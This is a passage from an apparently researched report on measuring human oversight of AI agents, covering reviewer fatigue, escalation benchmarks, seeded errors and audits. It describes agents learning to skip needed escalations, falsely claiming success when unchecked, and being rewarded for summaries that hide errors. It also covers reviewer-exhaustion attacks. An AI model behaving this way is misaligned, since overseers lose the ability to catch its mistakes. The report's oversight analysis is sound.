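Here *ℓ* is the number of actions the reviewer has already handled and *C* is their capacity. Until they reach capacity, they catch every dangerous action. After that, each review lowers their reliability by *s*, which Turan sets at 2 percentage points, until it reaches a floor *r*min of 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches all dangerous actions after 25 reviews, 60% after 45, and 20% from 65 onwards.

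Turan applied the model to 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, many of them difficult to judge. He labelled 83 of them as needing approval or blocking. An AI model scored each action for risk, and the agent escalated those that scored above a threshold. A dangerous action can get through because the agent doesn't escalate it or because a tired reviewer approves it. With a lower threshold, the agent misses fewer dangerous actions, but the reviewer has more to check.

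| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, escalating every action lets through about 47 of the 83 dangerous actions, while escalating 64% of actions lets through about 35. The company would stop about 12 more dangerous actions with over a third fewer reviews.

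The model gives a reason not to escalate every action, but it doesn't support escalating as few as possible. Even for the reviewer who tires most easily, the best policy sends nearly two thirds of actions to a person, because the automatic scoring is too unreliable to decide them alone. If the refund company's agent escalates 20% of its cases and the best rate is 30%, a target of 10% would move it further from the best rate.

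The result also depends on the order in which actions reach the reviewer. In the model, an extra review does harm only by tiring the person before a dangerous action arrives, so if reviewers saw the riskiest actions first, adding safer ones at the end of the queue wouldn't make them miss more dangerous ones. A coding agent that stops and waits for approval usually can't sort its requests this way, but the refund company can because its refunds wait in a queue. It might gain more by reviewing doubtful refunds at the start of a shift than by escalating fewer.

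The fatigue curve is the weakest part of the model. Turan assumed its shape and didn't measure it, and he presents the best escalation rates as consequences of that assumption, not findings about real people. He also assumes that a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake, whereas Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. If a fresh reviewer caught 17% and the curve otherwise kept its shape, the best escalation rate for a capacity of 25 would still be 64%, but even at that rate reviewers would stop only about 10% of the dangerous actions instead of 58%.

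Reviewers can even disagree about which actions are dangerous. Turan had an AI model judge the 125 actions in the role of three different reviewers. The cautious reviewer considered 45 of them safe, and the pragmatic one 87. A company's best escalation rate would therefore depend on whose judgment it used.

Fatigue can also be a security problem. Turan simulated an attacker who surrounds one malicious action with harmless ones to wear out the reviewer. When the agent escalated 88% of routine actions, the malicious action got through 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. When it escalated 26%, the attack didn't work until there were about 100 harmless actions. These figures rest on the same assumed curve, but they give a reason to keep trivial requests away from reviewers even when their time is free.

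### Sending cases to people who get tired

Turan credits the main ideas to earlier research on deferral, the problem of deciding which cases an AI system should pass to an expert. The escalation rule described earlier treats a reviewer's detection rate as fixed. Two deferral methods account for how much work each person already has.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a method for teams that check possible fraud. It estimates how likely each analyst is to be right about each case, then divides the cases between the AI system and the analysts to minimise the expected cost of errors. No analyst can receive more cases than their daily limit, which a manager can change when staffing changes. In simulations with nine analysts, DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with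 other methods.

A limit of this kind recognizes that human time is scarce without counting every use of it as a loss. The company decides how much review it can provide, then looks for the cases where review helps most. But the analysts in these tests were simulated and didn't tire, so they were as accurate on their last case as on their first.

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, drop that assumption. Their method, FALCON, keeps count of how many cases a person has handled and learns when to stop sending more. They model accuracy as rising briefly while the person warms up and then falling along an S-shaped curve:

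accuracy = *w*base + (*w*peak − *w*base) ÷ (1 + e^(*k*(*ρ* − *m*)))

In this formula, *ρ* is the number of cases handled so far, *w*peak is the person's best accuracy, and *w*base is the lowest it falls to. *m* is the number of cases at which accuracy has fallen halfway from *w*peak to *w*base, and *k* sets how sharply it falls. In one example, scaled to a session of 100 cases, a person starts at 90% accuracy, reaches almost 100% after about five cases, and has fallen halfway to 70%, or to about 85%, by about the 38th.

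On four sets of images, FALCON was more accurate than other deferral methods for any given share of cases sent to a person. It also worked with patterns of fatigue that weren't in its training data. It sends easy cases to the AI system even when the person is fresh, and it may send hard ones there late in the session, because a tired person is more likely to get them wrong.

The warm-up matters for a company that wants very few escalations, because if people need a few cases to reach their best, a reviewer who sees one case every few hours may never warm up. Zhang and colleagues took the general shape of their curves from psychological research, but they simulated the people, as Turan did. They also assumed that nobody recovers during a session and that everyone is fresh the next day. A company would have to measure how its own reviewers' accuracy changes over a shift before using such a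 method.

### Fewer readings of each mammogram

Breast cancer screening provides much stronger evidence that an organisation can safely cut human review. In many screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, but Lund University notes that radiologists are in short supply. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could reduce the number of readings.

The AI system gave each examination a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the examinations with low or intermediate scores and two read those with high scores, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

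*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of the two groups between April 2021 and December 2022.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
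| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, either before the next screening or within two years. They include cancers that radiologists missed, so counting them can reveal harm that the number of readings or detected cancers might not show. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The data were compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so the method narrowly met that standard.

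In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that AI-supported reading cut radiologists' reading workload by 44.3%. Using one reader instead of two for every woman would have cut it by 50%, so the great majority of examinations must have had a single reader.

At that stage, radiologists using AI had found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.1 without it, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine. Those using AI called back slightly more women for further tests, 2.2% against 2.0%, while false positives were 1.5% in both groups. The difference in detection narrowly missed statistical significance, so the researchers claimed only that detection had not declined. A later analysis put the detection rates at 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000, an expert panel noted in *European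 Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

The trial changed the number of readers and gave them AI marks on the image at the same time, so it doesn't show that radiologists get better at reading mammograms by reading fewer. The marks may account for most of the extra cancers found. A hospital that dropped the second reader without adding AI couldn't expect the same result. The GEMINI researchers, who wrote about the interim workload figures, also caution that the benefits depend on the AI tool and how a programme uses it.

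### What made the mammography cut defensible

The Swedish researchers measured missed cancers as well as hours saved. They also randomly assigned women to the comparison group, so differences in age or health are unlikely to explain the results. Anthropic's experiment also measured misses, and it compared people and auto mode on the same commands. But Anthropic's figures on harm in real sessions could reflect other differences between the sessions.

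At least one radiologist also read every examination, so the AI system couldn't clear a woman by itself. The trial therefore supports going from two readers to one, which is a much smaller step than going from one to none. Under auto mode, by contrast, no person sees most of the agent's actions before they happen. For the refund company, the nearest equivalent to the trial would be taking a second reviewer off simple cases. The trial doesn't directly support letting the agent pay out those cases alone.

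The saving also came from examinations with low or intermediate risk scores, while women with high scores still had two readers. Limiting review time for every examination would have saved the same hours but taken attention away from the women most likely to have cancer.

Evidence this good takes years to collect. The trial finished enrolling women in December 2022, and its results on interval cancers came out in January 2026. An AI company may replace the model behind its agent several times in three years, and a result for one version may not hold for the next. Refund errors come to light much sooner than missed cancers, so the refund company could repeat a smaller trial each time its agent changed. For rare and disastrous mistakes, such as the loss of a customer database, the company would have to rely on planted tests like Anthropic's, because waiting for enough real failures would be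 slow and costly.

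## Can an agent learn not to ask for help?

When a company replaces the model behind its agent, the new model may ask for help more or less often than the old one. This is partly due to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a program called a grader scores each attempt, and the training strengthens behaviour that scored well. If the score includes a penalty for each question, or no credit for necessary ones, the agent can learn to carry on when it should ask, even if nobody intended this.

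Most of the research is about questions to the customer or user, not escalations to a reviewer. Both take a person's time, so the incentive not to ask is similar. But a customer mainly wants the task finished, while a reviewer is there to stop mistakes.

### The price of a question

The simplest reward of this kind is

reward = task score − λ × number of questions

Here λ (lambda) is the amount subtracted from the task score for each question. An agent trained on this reward does best by asking only when the answer would raise its expected score by more than λ. Suppose the refund agent scores 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. On a doubtful claim, it has a 90% chance of being right alone and a 98% chance after asking a reviewer. Asking adds 0.08 to its expected score, so it should ask if λ is 0.05 but not if λ is 0.10.

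This assumes that the grader notices every wrong refund. If it misses half of them, acting alone looks better than it is:

| Share of errors the grader catches | Average score alone | Average score after asking | Apparent gain | Best choice if λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.08 | Ask |
| Half | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.04 | Act alone |

If the grader catches a share *g* of errors, the agent learns to behave as if each question cost λ ÷ *g*. If the grader catches none, the agent learns never to ask. Similarly, a company that doesn't count its losses from errors will conclude that it shouldn't use reviewers.

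Even when the penalty for asking is set correctly, an overconfident agent asks too rarely. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) studies when a weaker model should defer to a stronger one, and concludes that its method works only if the weaker model's confidence is accurate. The incentive is worse if the agent reports its own results. In the model in *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), an agent earns a bonus for each success it claims, and its best policy is always to claim success when nobody verifies the outcome.

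Scoring each task separately can also undervalue a question. *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026) points out that a question has an immediate cost, while its benefit may come only in later tasks. Suppose the refund agent could ask a manager once whether the 30-day limit includes public holidays, and the answer would add 0.02 to its score on each of the next 100 refunds. The question is worth 2 in total, but if training considers each refund separately, the gain of 0.02 is less than the cost of 0.05.

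After training, companies can also make an agent ask for help less often. According to *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), the restaurant-booking company OpenTable uses customer-service agents whose escalation thresholds it can adjust when staffing is tight. This makes some sense, since a reviewer's time is more valuable when the queue is long. But a wrong refund costs the same however busy the staff are, so a company that sets the threshold by staffing alone may let more errors through on its busiest days. A vendor that charges for each case its agent closes without human help has another reason to set the threshold high.

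### How customer-service benchmarks score a transfer

Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks with a fixed scoring rule. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* suggests that developers keep working on automation partly because benchmarks focus so narrowly on whether agents complete tasks on their own.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline. The agent scores 1 if the database ends up exactly as it should and the customer has received any required information, and 0 otherwise. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can still score 1 if it returns an item without asking the customer for the confirmation that the shop's policy requires.

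*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) explains that a transfer to a human ends the conversation and triggers the grading. The grader then checks the database as usual. If the right outcome was to change nothing, for example because the ticket was non-refundable, a transfer can pass. If the right outcome was a change, a transfer scores 0, the same as a wrong change. An agent with a 10% chance of making the right change therefore averages 0.1 by guessing and 0 by transferring the case.

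This doesn't always discourage transfers. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail ones. An agent that immediately transferred every customer should do about as well, so needless transfers can earn considerable credit on the airline tasks.

The telecom tasks in Barres, Dong and colleagues' *τ²-Bench* (2025) are stricter. The agent must guide a simulated customer through repairing a phone's settings, and its score depends only on whether the phone works at the end. Barres and colleagues also checked that no task counts as solved until every necessary fix is in place, so an agent that transfers the customer to a human before then scores 0, even if the transfer was sensible.

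A leaderboard can also reward transfers by accident. Liu examined the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which ran a general-purpose agent on the airline tasks. The agent often ended conversations without triggering grading, and the leaderboard recorded those attempts as failures. Transferring the customer did trigger grading, so it gave the agent a chance to score. When Liu graded the missing attempts, the agent's accuracy on 41 tasks rose from 30% to 43%, closing the gap with an agent built for the benchmark. The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed the error and added a warning in October 2026.

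Other scoring rules directly measure whether the agent was right to escalate. Under one in *SCOPE* (2026), an agent passes only if it escalated a case that warranted escalation or kept one that didn't. On a five-point scale for airline agents in *AutoMetrics* (2025), both missed and unnecessary transfers lower the score.

Unnecessary hand-offs are a problem. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) tests models on simulated customers with different personalities. Where escalation was possible, the models handed off 31.2% of conversations with one type of customer, compared with 3.8% with a neutral customer. The benchmark graded 152 of those 179 hand-offs as wrong. On one task, 17 of 20 models passed the case to a manager and failed, while the other three answered the customer's question from the records and closed the case. Penalizing such hand-offs is reasonable, but if missed escalations carry no penalty,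 an agent can score well by never escalating.

### Testing whether agents notice what they don't know

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary benchmarks give an agent that makes a lucky guess the same score as one that asks a careful question. They removed or obscured three to five necessary pieces of information in each of their benchmark's 300 programming and database tasks. The agent can get this information only by asking a simulated person, and it usually has to start work before it can see that something is missing.

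They score questions by precision, the share that concern a real gap, and recall, the share of gaps the agent resolves. Ask-F1 combines the two as twice their product divided by their sum. An agent that resolves 80% of the gaps but asks 50 questions, 8% of them relevant, scores only 14.5%.

The table gives results on the database tasks for models available in April 2026. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

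| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps resolved | Relevant questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |

On the programming tasks, no model solved more than 9.4% when it had to ask.

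These falls exaggerate how often agents would fail in ordinary work, because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never solve without asking, and one missed gap is enough to fail a task. If gaps were independent, an agent that resolves each one 61% of the time would resolve all four in a task only about 14% of the time. The share of gaps resolved is more informative, and the two GPT models missed more than three quarters of them.

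### Penalties that depend on the question

A flat charge for every question is a blunt way to save people's time. *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization* (2026) reports that penalising the number of interactions can reduce the user's effort but also make the agent worse at the task. *IntentRL* (2026), a method for research agents, instead penalises questions that repeat earlier ones or stray from what the user wants. Two other methods set different rewards for different questions:

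| Method | What the agent does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* | Asks only questions that are easy to answer | +0.05 per session |
| | Asks something the user can't answer | −0.1 per question |
| | Asks something that requires extra work from the user | −0.5 per question |
| Trinh and colleagues | Asks about a real gap | +0.3 per question |
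| | Asks an irrelevant or repeated question | −0.1 per question |
| | Finishes the task | The share of gaps found, from 0 to 1 |

Sun and colleagues add their reward to a score for completing the task and another for following the user's preferences. They trained a 36-billion-parameter model to find the parts of a program that need changing. When requests were vague, the share of sessions in which the model asked a question rose from 50% to 100%. It still rarely asked when requests were precise. Its task score rose from 38.6 to 56.3 out of 100.

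The penalties therefore made the agent ask more often. When Sun and colleagues removed the reward for easy questions and the penalties for difficult ones, the agent increasingly asked questions that users couldn't answer or had to research, and its task score was 53.4. Their evaluation also discourages silence by counting a wrong answer to a vague request as a heavy burden on the user if the agent never asked.

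The largest penalty could still be a problem for oversight, which sometimes depends on laborious checks. A wrong answer loses the agent at most 1 point, and a question that creates work for the user is worth asking only if it raises the expected task score by more than 0.5. Suppose the refund agent has a 60% chance of being right, and a reviewer could settle the matter by phoning the warehouse. The call would raise the expected score by at most 0.4, so the agent would learn not to ask for it.

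In Trinh and colleagues' scheme, a question with probability *q* of being relevant has an average reward of 0.3*q* − 0.1(1 − *q*), which is positive whenever *q* is above 25%. The final reward for finding gaps adds to the incentive to ask. After training on 120 tasks, a model with 32 billion parameters found more gaps, asked more relevant questions and solved more of the 30 tasks held back for testing. Training on either database or programming tasks also improved its questions on the other kind. Thirty tasks is a small test, and the method requires a list of every gap. Trinh and colleagues had this list because they created the gaps, but a company has no such list for its real refunds.

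Simulated people are another weakness of this research. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues that they are unreliable substitutes for real users, and Barres and colleagues measured error rates of 40% for simulated customers in retail tasks and 16% in telecom tasks. Sun and colleagues tested their agent with 33 real people who had programming experience. It asked questions in 98% of sessions, and participants considered the number about right in 79%. But it asked more questions that took real effort to answer than the other agents did, partly because the simulated users had misjudged what people find difficult.

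### Training an agent to ask

Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and encourages other developers to do the same. That training may help explain why Claude Code asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Across 500,000 sessions, its questions also increased faster with task complexity than people's interruptions did. Claude Code evidently still asks for help despite commercial pressure to save users' time.

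The data don't show whether Claude asks often enough. Complex tasks probably have more gaps, so an agent could ask twice as many questions on them and still leave more gaps unresolved. Anthropic also says that product features such as Plan Mode may affect how often Claude asks. On HiL-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved only 34.6% of the gaps in programming tasks. In 45% of one class of its failures on the database tasks, it recognised in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. Elsewhere, Anthropic describes knowing when to stop and ask as part of what it calls one of the harder unsolved problems in building agents.

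Newer models seem to ask better questions. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models on customer-service and shopping tasks. On the telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 asked an average of 5.7 questions and gained 5.5 points over not asking, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. A manager who ranked the two by how rarely they asked would choose GPT-6-Astra for the wrong reason, since its advantage comes from what it asks.

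### Why needless questions also harm oversight

Zhang and colleagues measured the cost of questions as well as their number. Each question has a cost of 1 unit, plus up to 1 more if it is hard to read and up to 1 more if the agent could have done without it. Two annotators then compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. Excluding ties, they found the conversation with the higher cost more tiring 75% of the time. Needless questions explained most of this, and question length very little.

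This matters because reviewers' attention is limited. If half of the refund company's 2,000 escalations were unnecessary, removing them would free 50 hours a month. Reviewers could then spend six minutes on each remaining case instead of three, for the same $4,000.

A limit on questions saves attention but also removes useful questions:

| Most questions allowed | Reduction in attention cost | Total task score kept | Gain from asking kept |
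|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 94% | 80% |

A limit of one question loses about half of what asking achieves, as the last column shows. A strict limit looks nearly harmless in the third column because agents can do much of the work without asking anything. Just telling agents to ask sparingly reduced the attention cost by 16% and lowered the average task score from 49.4 to 47.0.

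Checking each question before the agent sends it works better. Zhang and colleagues had the model compare its proposed questions with a record of what the user had already said. This removed 20% of the least valuable questions and only 5% of the most valuable. Even so, agents with no limit learned only 31.1% of the preferences that simulated shoppers held back, so on those tasks asking too few useful questions was a bigger problem than asking too many needless ones.

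An escalation can also be justified but unhelpful. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) examined reports from coding agents that had met an obstacle they couldn't remove, and rated 25.9% of the reports only partly sufficient for a person to take over. The agents usually described what had failed but often left out what they had already fixed or checked, which a reviewer would have to spend time working out.

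Asking for help late can also do harm. In the Taobao experiment, Wang and colleagues found that chats were longer and service was worse when people took over because a customer had become frustrated. Workers who stepped in on their own initiative, before the algorithm raised an alert, could resolve problems and partly repair the customer's mood. Frustrated customers may also have had harder problems, so the delay may not explain the whole difference. But an agent that learns to put off asking could leave people with cases that are harder to resolve.

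### When approvals become training data

Reviewers' decisions could affect an agent's behaviour if developers treat approvals as evidence of good work. Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi describe a possible feedback loop in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. A tired reviewer approves proposals after a quick look, and developers use those approvals to train the next version of the agent. The training then favours confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. These make careful review harder and lead to more careless approvals.

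No one has to want weaker oversight for this to happen. Suppose a developer compares two refund agents by how often reviewers approve their proposals, and reviewers approve every correct one:

| Agent | Wrong proposals | Errors reviewers catch | Proposals approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful agent with full explanations | 2% | 70% | 98.6% |
| Less accurate agent with full explanations | 6% | 70% | 95.8% |
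| Less accurate agent with confident summaries | 6% | 20% | 98.8% |

When agents explain their work in full, reviewers approve the careful agent's work more often, as they should. If confident summaries cut the share of errors that reviewers detect to 20%, they approve the less accurate agent's work more often, although it makes three times as many errors. Training on approvals would then reward an agent for writing summaries that make errors harder to see.

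Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi call the loop "potential" and argue their position without testing it in an experiment. The loop's first step has good evidence, since Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. The second step is plausible, because developers commonly train models on human feedback and often judge agents by how frequently users disapprove. But the paper doesn't show that any company has trained an agent on careless approvals. For the last step, the paper relies partly on research showing that people prefer chatbots that agree with them, which suggests that training on people's ratings can favour agreeable answers over accurate ones.

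Developers also increasingly use AI models instead of people to rate outputs. That could weaken this loop, though the three researchers warn that it also makes human feedback a less dependable way to correct the system. To test the loop, a developer could train one copy of an agent on hurried reviewers' approvals and another on outcomes that someone had checked. New reviewers would then examine work from both copies, with the same known errors planted in each. If they caught fewer errors in the first copy's work, training on hurried approvals would have made the agent harder to oversee.

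## How can oversight be measured without rewarding its absence?

Human-minutes per decision and the escalation rate both look better when people stop checking. To avoid this problem, a measure has to count the errors that get through. A company can plant known errors among real cases, audit decisions that no person reviewed, judge escalations by the errors they contain, and put the cost of missed errors in the same budget as reviewers' wages. It can also change the reviewers' working conditions. All of these steps cost money, and people can game every one of them.

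### Planting errors for reviewers to find

A seeded error is a mistake that an organisation places among real cases to test whether reviewers catch it. Because the organisation knows the right answer, it can calculate a detection rate, which ordinary review records don't provide.

Airports have long used a version called threat image projection. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the image was planted. If it was, she checks the bag again with the planted image removed. The US Transportation Security Administration's page *Threat Image Projection* describes the system as a way to keep officers attentive, assess them individually and plan their training.

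In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners found a larger share of the planted images than of the items in covert tests (79%), so their scores overstated how well they detected real items. Planted errors are therefore better for comparing reviewers, or tracking them over time, than for estimating how many real errors they catch.

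Airports also hope that the extra targets will keep screeners alert when real weapons are rare. The average score at this airport rose over the four years, but there was no comparison group. Screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognise the images, since the airport guaranteed to replace only 10% of them each year. Some images are also easy to spot as fakes. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger note in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some look artificial, and screeners in an earlier study cited by Buser and colleagues judged about a third to be unrealistic.

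### Seeded errors in agents' work

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. Researchers have begun to plant errors for human evaluators too. Anthropic, for example, showed a dangerous command to each of 1,053 testers.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six programming tasks each, in two rounds, with a coding agent. In one task per round, the agent's code contained a hidden defect that passed the supplied tests. Participants fixed 28% of these defects in the first round and, after seeing how their solutions had done, 51% in the second. The feedback may have taught them to look harder, but everyone received it, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

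A company can't get the same information by asking reviewers how well they did. When participants missed a hidden defect, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Their alertness also seemed to fade fast. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects straight after a task in which the tests had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The samples are small, but if the pattern holds, catching one planted error keeps a reviewer alert only briefly, so a company should spread planted errors through the whole shift.

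The score also depends heavily on which errors the company plants. In the same study, the share of defects that participants fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The best system caught 71, and the seven errors that no system caught were all deletions of information. A refund company that planted only wrong amounts wouldn't learn whether its reviewers notice a missing receipt. Litvak also cautions that nobody knows how closely the planted errors match those in real papers.

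A test of reviewers needs correct cases as well as planted errors, because a reviewer who objects to everything will catch every error. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system that rates teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and disputed 10% of the correct ratings. If refund reviewers raised false alarms at that rate, they would dispute 188 of the 1,880 correct decisions in a month's queue, more than the 84 wrong ones they catch.

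### What 100 seeded errors can show

Suppose the refund reviewers catch 70 of 100 seeded errors. With a different 100 they might have caught a few more or fewer. The usual margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.09

This gives a 95% interval of 61% to 79%, or 60% to 78% with the more accurate Wilson formula. At three minutes each, the 100 cases take five hours and cost $200, not including the work of inventing them. The software must block the planted refunds so that a missed one doesn't pay out real money.

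The same 100 cases can't rank individual reviewers. If four people share the queue, each sees 25 seeds, and someone who catches 18 of them could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 52% to 86%. Buser and colleagues found a similar problem at the airport. They measured reliability, the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences in skill. Multiplying the number of planted images by *k* changes a reliability of *r* to

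*k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Reaching a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication, took an average of 125 images per screener. Reaching 0.8, the minimum strongly recommended before a score has consequences for the person, took 214. If refund reviewers differed from each other about as much as screeners do, each would need more than eight months at 25 seeds a month to reach 0.8, so a monthly bonus for catching seeds would mostly reward luck.

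Seeds could speed up the experiment on review times described earlier, in which the refund company needed 356 wrong decisions per group to notice detection falling from 70% to 60%. Waiting for that many real errors would take six months. With planted errors, the company could finish in three months, using about 27 hours of reviewers' time, or roughly $1,070. But wrong decisions would then make up about 16% of the queue instead of 6%, which might make both groups more attentive than usual.

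If a company plants test errors only in the review queue, it learns only how well its reviewers catch them. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, propose planting flaws throughout the agents' work at AI companies and counting those that both the automatic monitors and the people backing them up miss. In the refund example, the agent escalates 120 of its 200 wrong decisions and reviewers catch 84 of those. The reviewers catch 70% of the errors they see, but the whole system catches 42% of all errors.

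The proposal has precedents outside AI. US clinical laboratories must test samples whose correct results only the regulator knows, or face sanctions. Pistillo and colleagues say nobody has published a comparable test of the people at AI companies who check what the monitors flag. At Anthropic, monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and people review about 50. Pistillo and colleagues also expect such tests to overstate real detection rates, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

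### Auditing the cases nobody reviewed

To check whether the agent should have escalated any of the 8,000 refund claims it decides alone each month, someone has to take a random sample and decide each claim without seeing the agent's answer. This blind audit is the only direct check on missed escalations. Seeds in the review queue can't reveal them. Wrongly refused customers may complain, but customers who received money they weren't owed probably won't. Invented claims can show how the agent handles cases of that kind, but not which real claims it got wrong.

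A clean audit can leave many errors undetected. If auditors check 300 refunds and find no errors, the earlier 3 ÷ *n* approximation puts the 95% upper limit on the true error rate at about 1%, so the 8,000 refunds could still include the example's 80 wrong ones. With 80 wrong refunds, an audit of 300 would find three on average, but about one audit in 20 would find none. Finding three would put the monthly total between about 27 and 232. If the auditors miss half of the errors, the upper limit after a clean audit doubles to 2%.

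Deciding a case from scratch takes longer than checking a proposal. At six minutes each, 300 audits take 30 hours and cost $1,200. The company could get more from that money by sampling large refunds more heavily and adjusting for this when it estimates the overall rate.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of payment checks in the main US food-benefit programme, illustrates why people should also check cases that software doesn't flag. When the AI missed some of the errors it could detect, reviewing only its flags brought 17 jurisdictions to their target, and adding ordinary review of other cases raised that to 25. Even when the AI found every detectable error, adding ordinary review raised the number from 21 to 27, because the AI could not detect some types of error.

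A company can also check a sample of an agent's outputs before it lets the agent decide more cases alone. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a method in which experts grade a limited number of outputs, and the company uses the grades to choose a rule for what to delegate. The method guarantees, with a probability the company sets, that the chosen rule meets its quality standard. The refund company could do this before raising the amount its agent may pay out. It would need a new sample if the agent or the mix of claims changed.

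A refund team that wanted a good result could pick easy cases for the audit, show the auditors the agent's answers, or call every disputed decision a matter of judgment. Someone outside the team should therefore draw the sample and settle the disputes.

### Judging escalations by what they contain

Audits allow precision and recall to replace the raw escalation rate. Precision is the share of escalated cases that needed a person, and recall is the share of cases needing a person that the agent escalated. For simplicity, suppose a refund needs a person whenever the agent's decision is wrong.

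At the start of this report, a better agent and an agent that had stopped asking for help produced identical figures. With invented error counts for each, recall separates them:

| | Starting point | Better agent | Agent that stops asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases escalated | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong decisions escalated | 120 | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong decisions kept | 80 | 40 | 140 |
| Precision | 6% | 6% | 6% |
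| Recall | 60% | 60% | 30% |

The third row comes from audits, and small audits can't estimate it well. To tell these two agents apart under the usual statistical standards, the company would need to audit about 1,260 of the cases each one kept.

Escalations with a precision of 6% are well worth making, even though 94% of them concern decisions that were right. A $2 review pays for itself if the chance of an error is above 1.9%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that false alarms can outnumber correct flags whenever the event is rare, even if the false alarm rate seems low. If a manager demanded a precision of 50%, the agent would have to decide many cases itself that a person should see.

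Combining the two numbers can also mislead. Ask-F1, the score that Trinh and colleagues use for agents' questions, gives precision and recall equal weight. It rises from 11% to 18% in the earlier case, where the agent escalates only its 1,000 most doubtful refunds, which contain 110 of the 120 errors. If reviewers catch 70% of the errors they see, the company saves $2,000 in wages and misses seven more errors. The change is worthwhile if each error costs $150 ($1,050 in total) but not if each costs $500 ($3,500 in total), yet the score improves by the same amount in both cases.

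*READY or Not* avoids part of this problem by fixing the reliability a company requires and then measuring how much human review each agent needs to reach it. When the agent finishes its work before anyone decides whether to escalate, changing the escalation threshold doesn't change the work. The company can therefore use one set of completed cases to calculate the results each threshold would have produced. It could still make the figures look good by setting the required reliability low.

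Reversals on appeal are easy to count, and the appeals come from people with a reason to object. The count leaves out wrong decisions that nobody appeals, and a company can lower it by making appeals difficult. A rise in reversals is a useful warning, but a low number is reassuring only if audits of unappealed decisions also find few errors.

### Putting missed errors in the same budget

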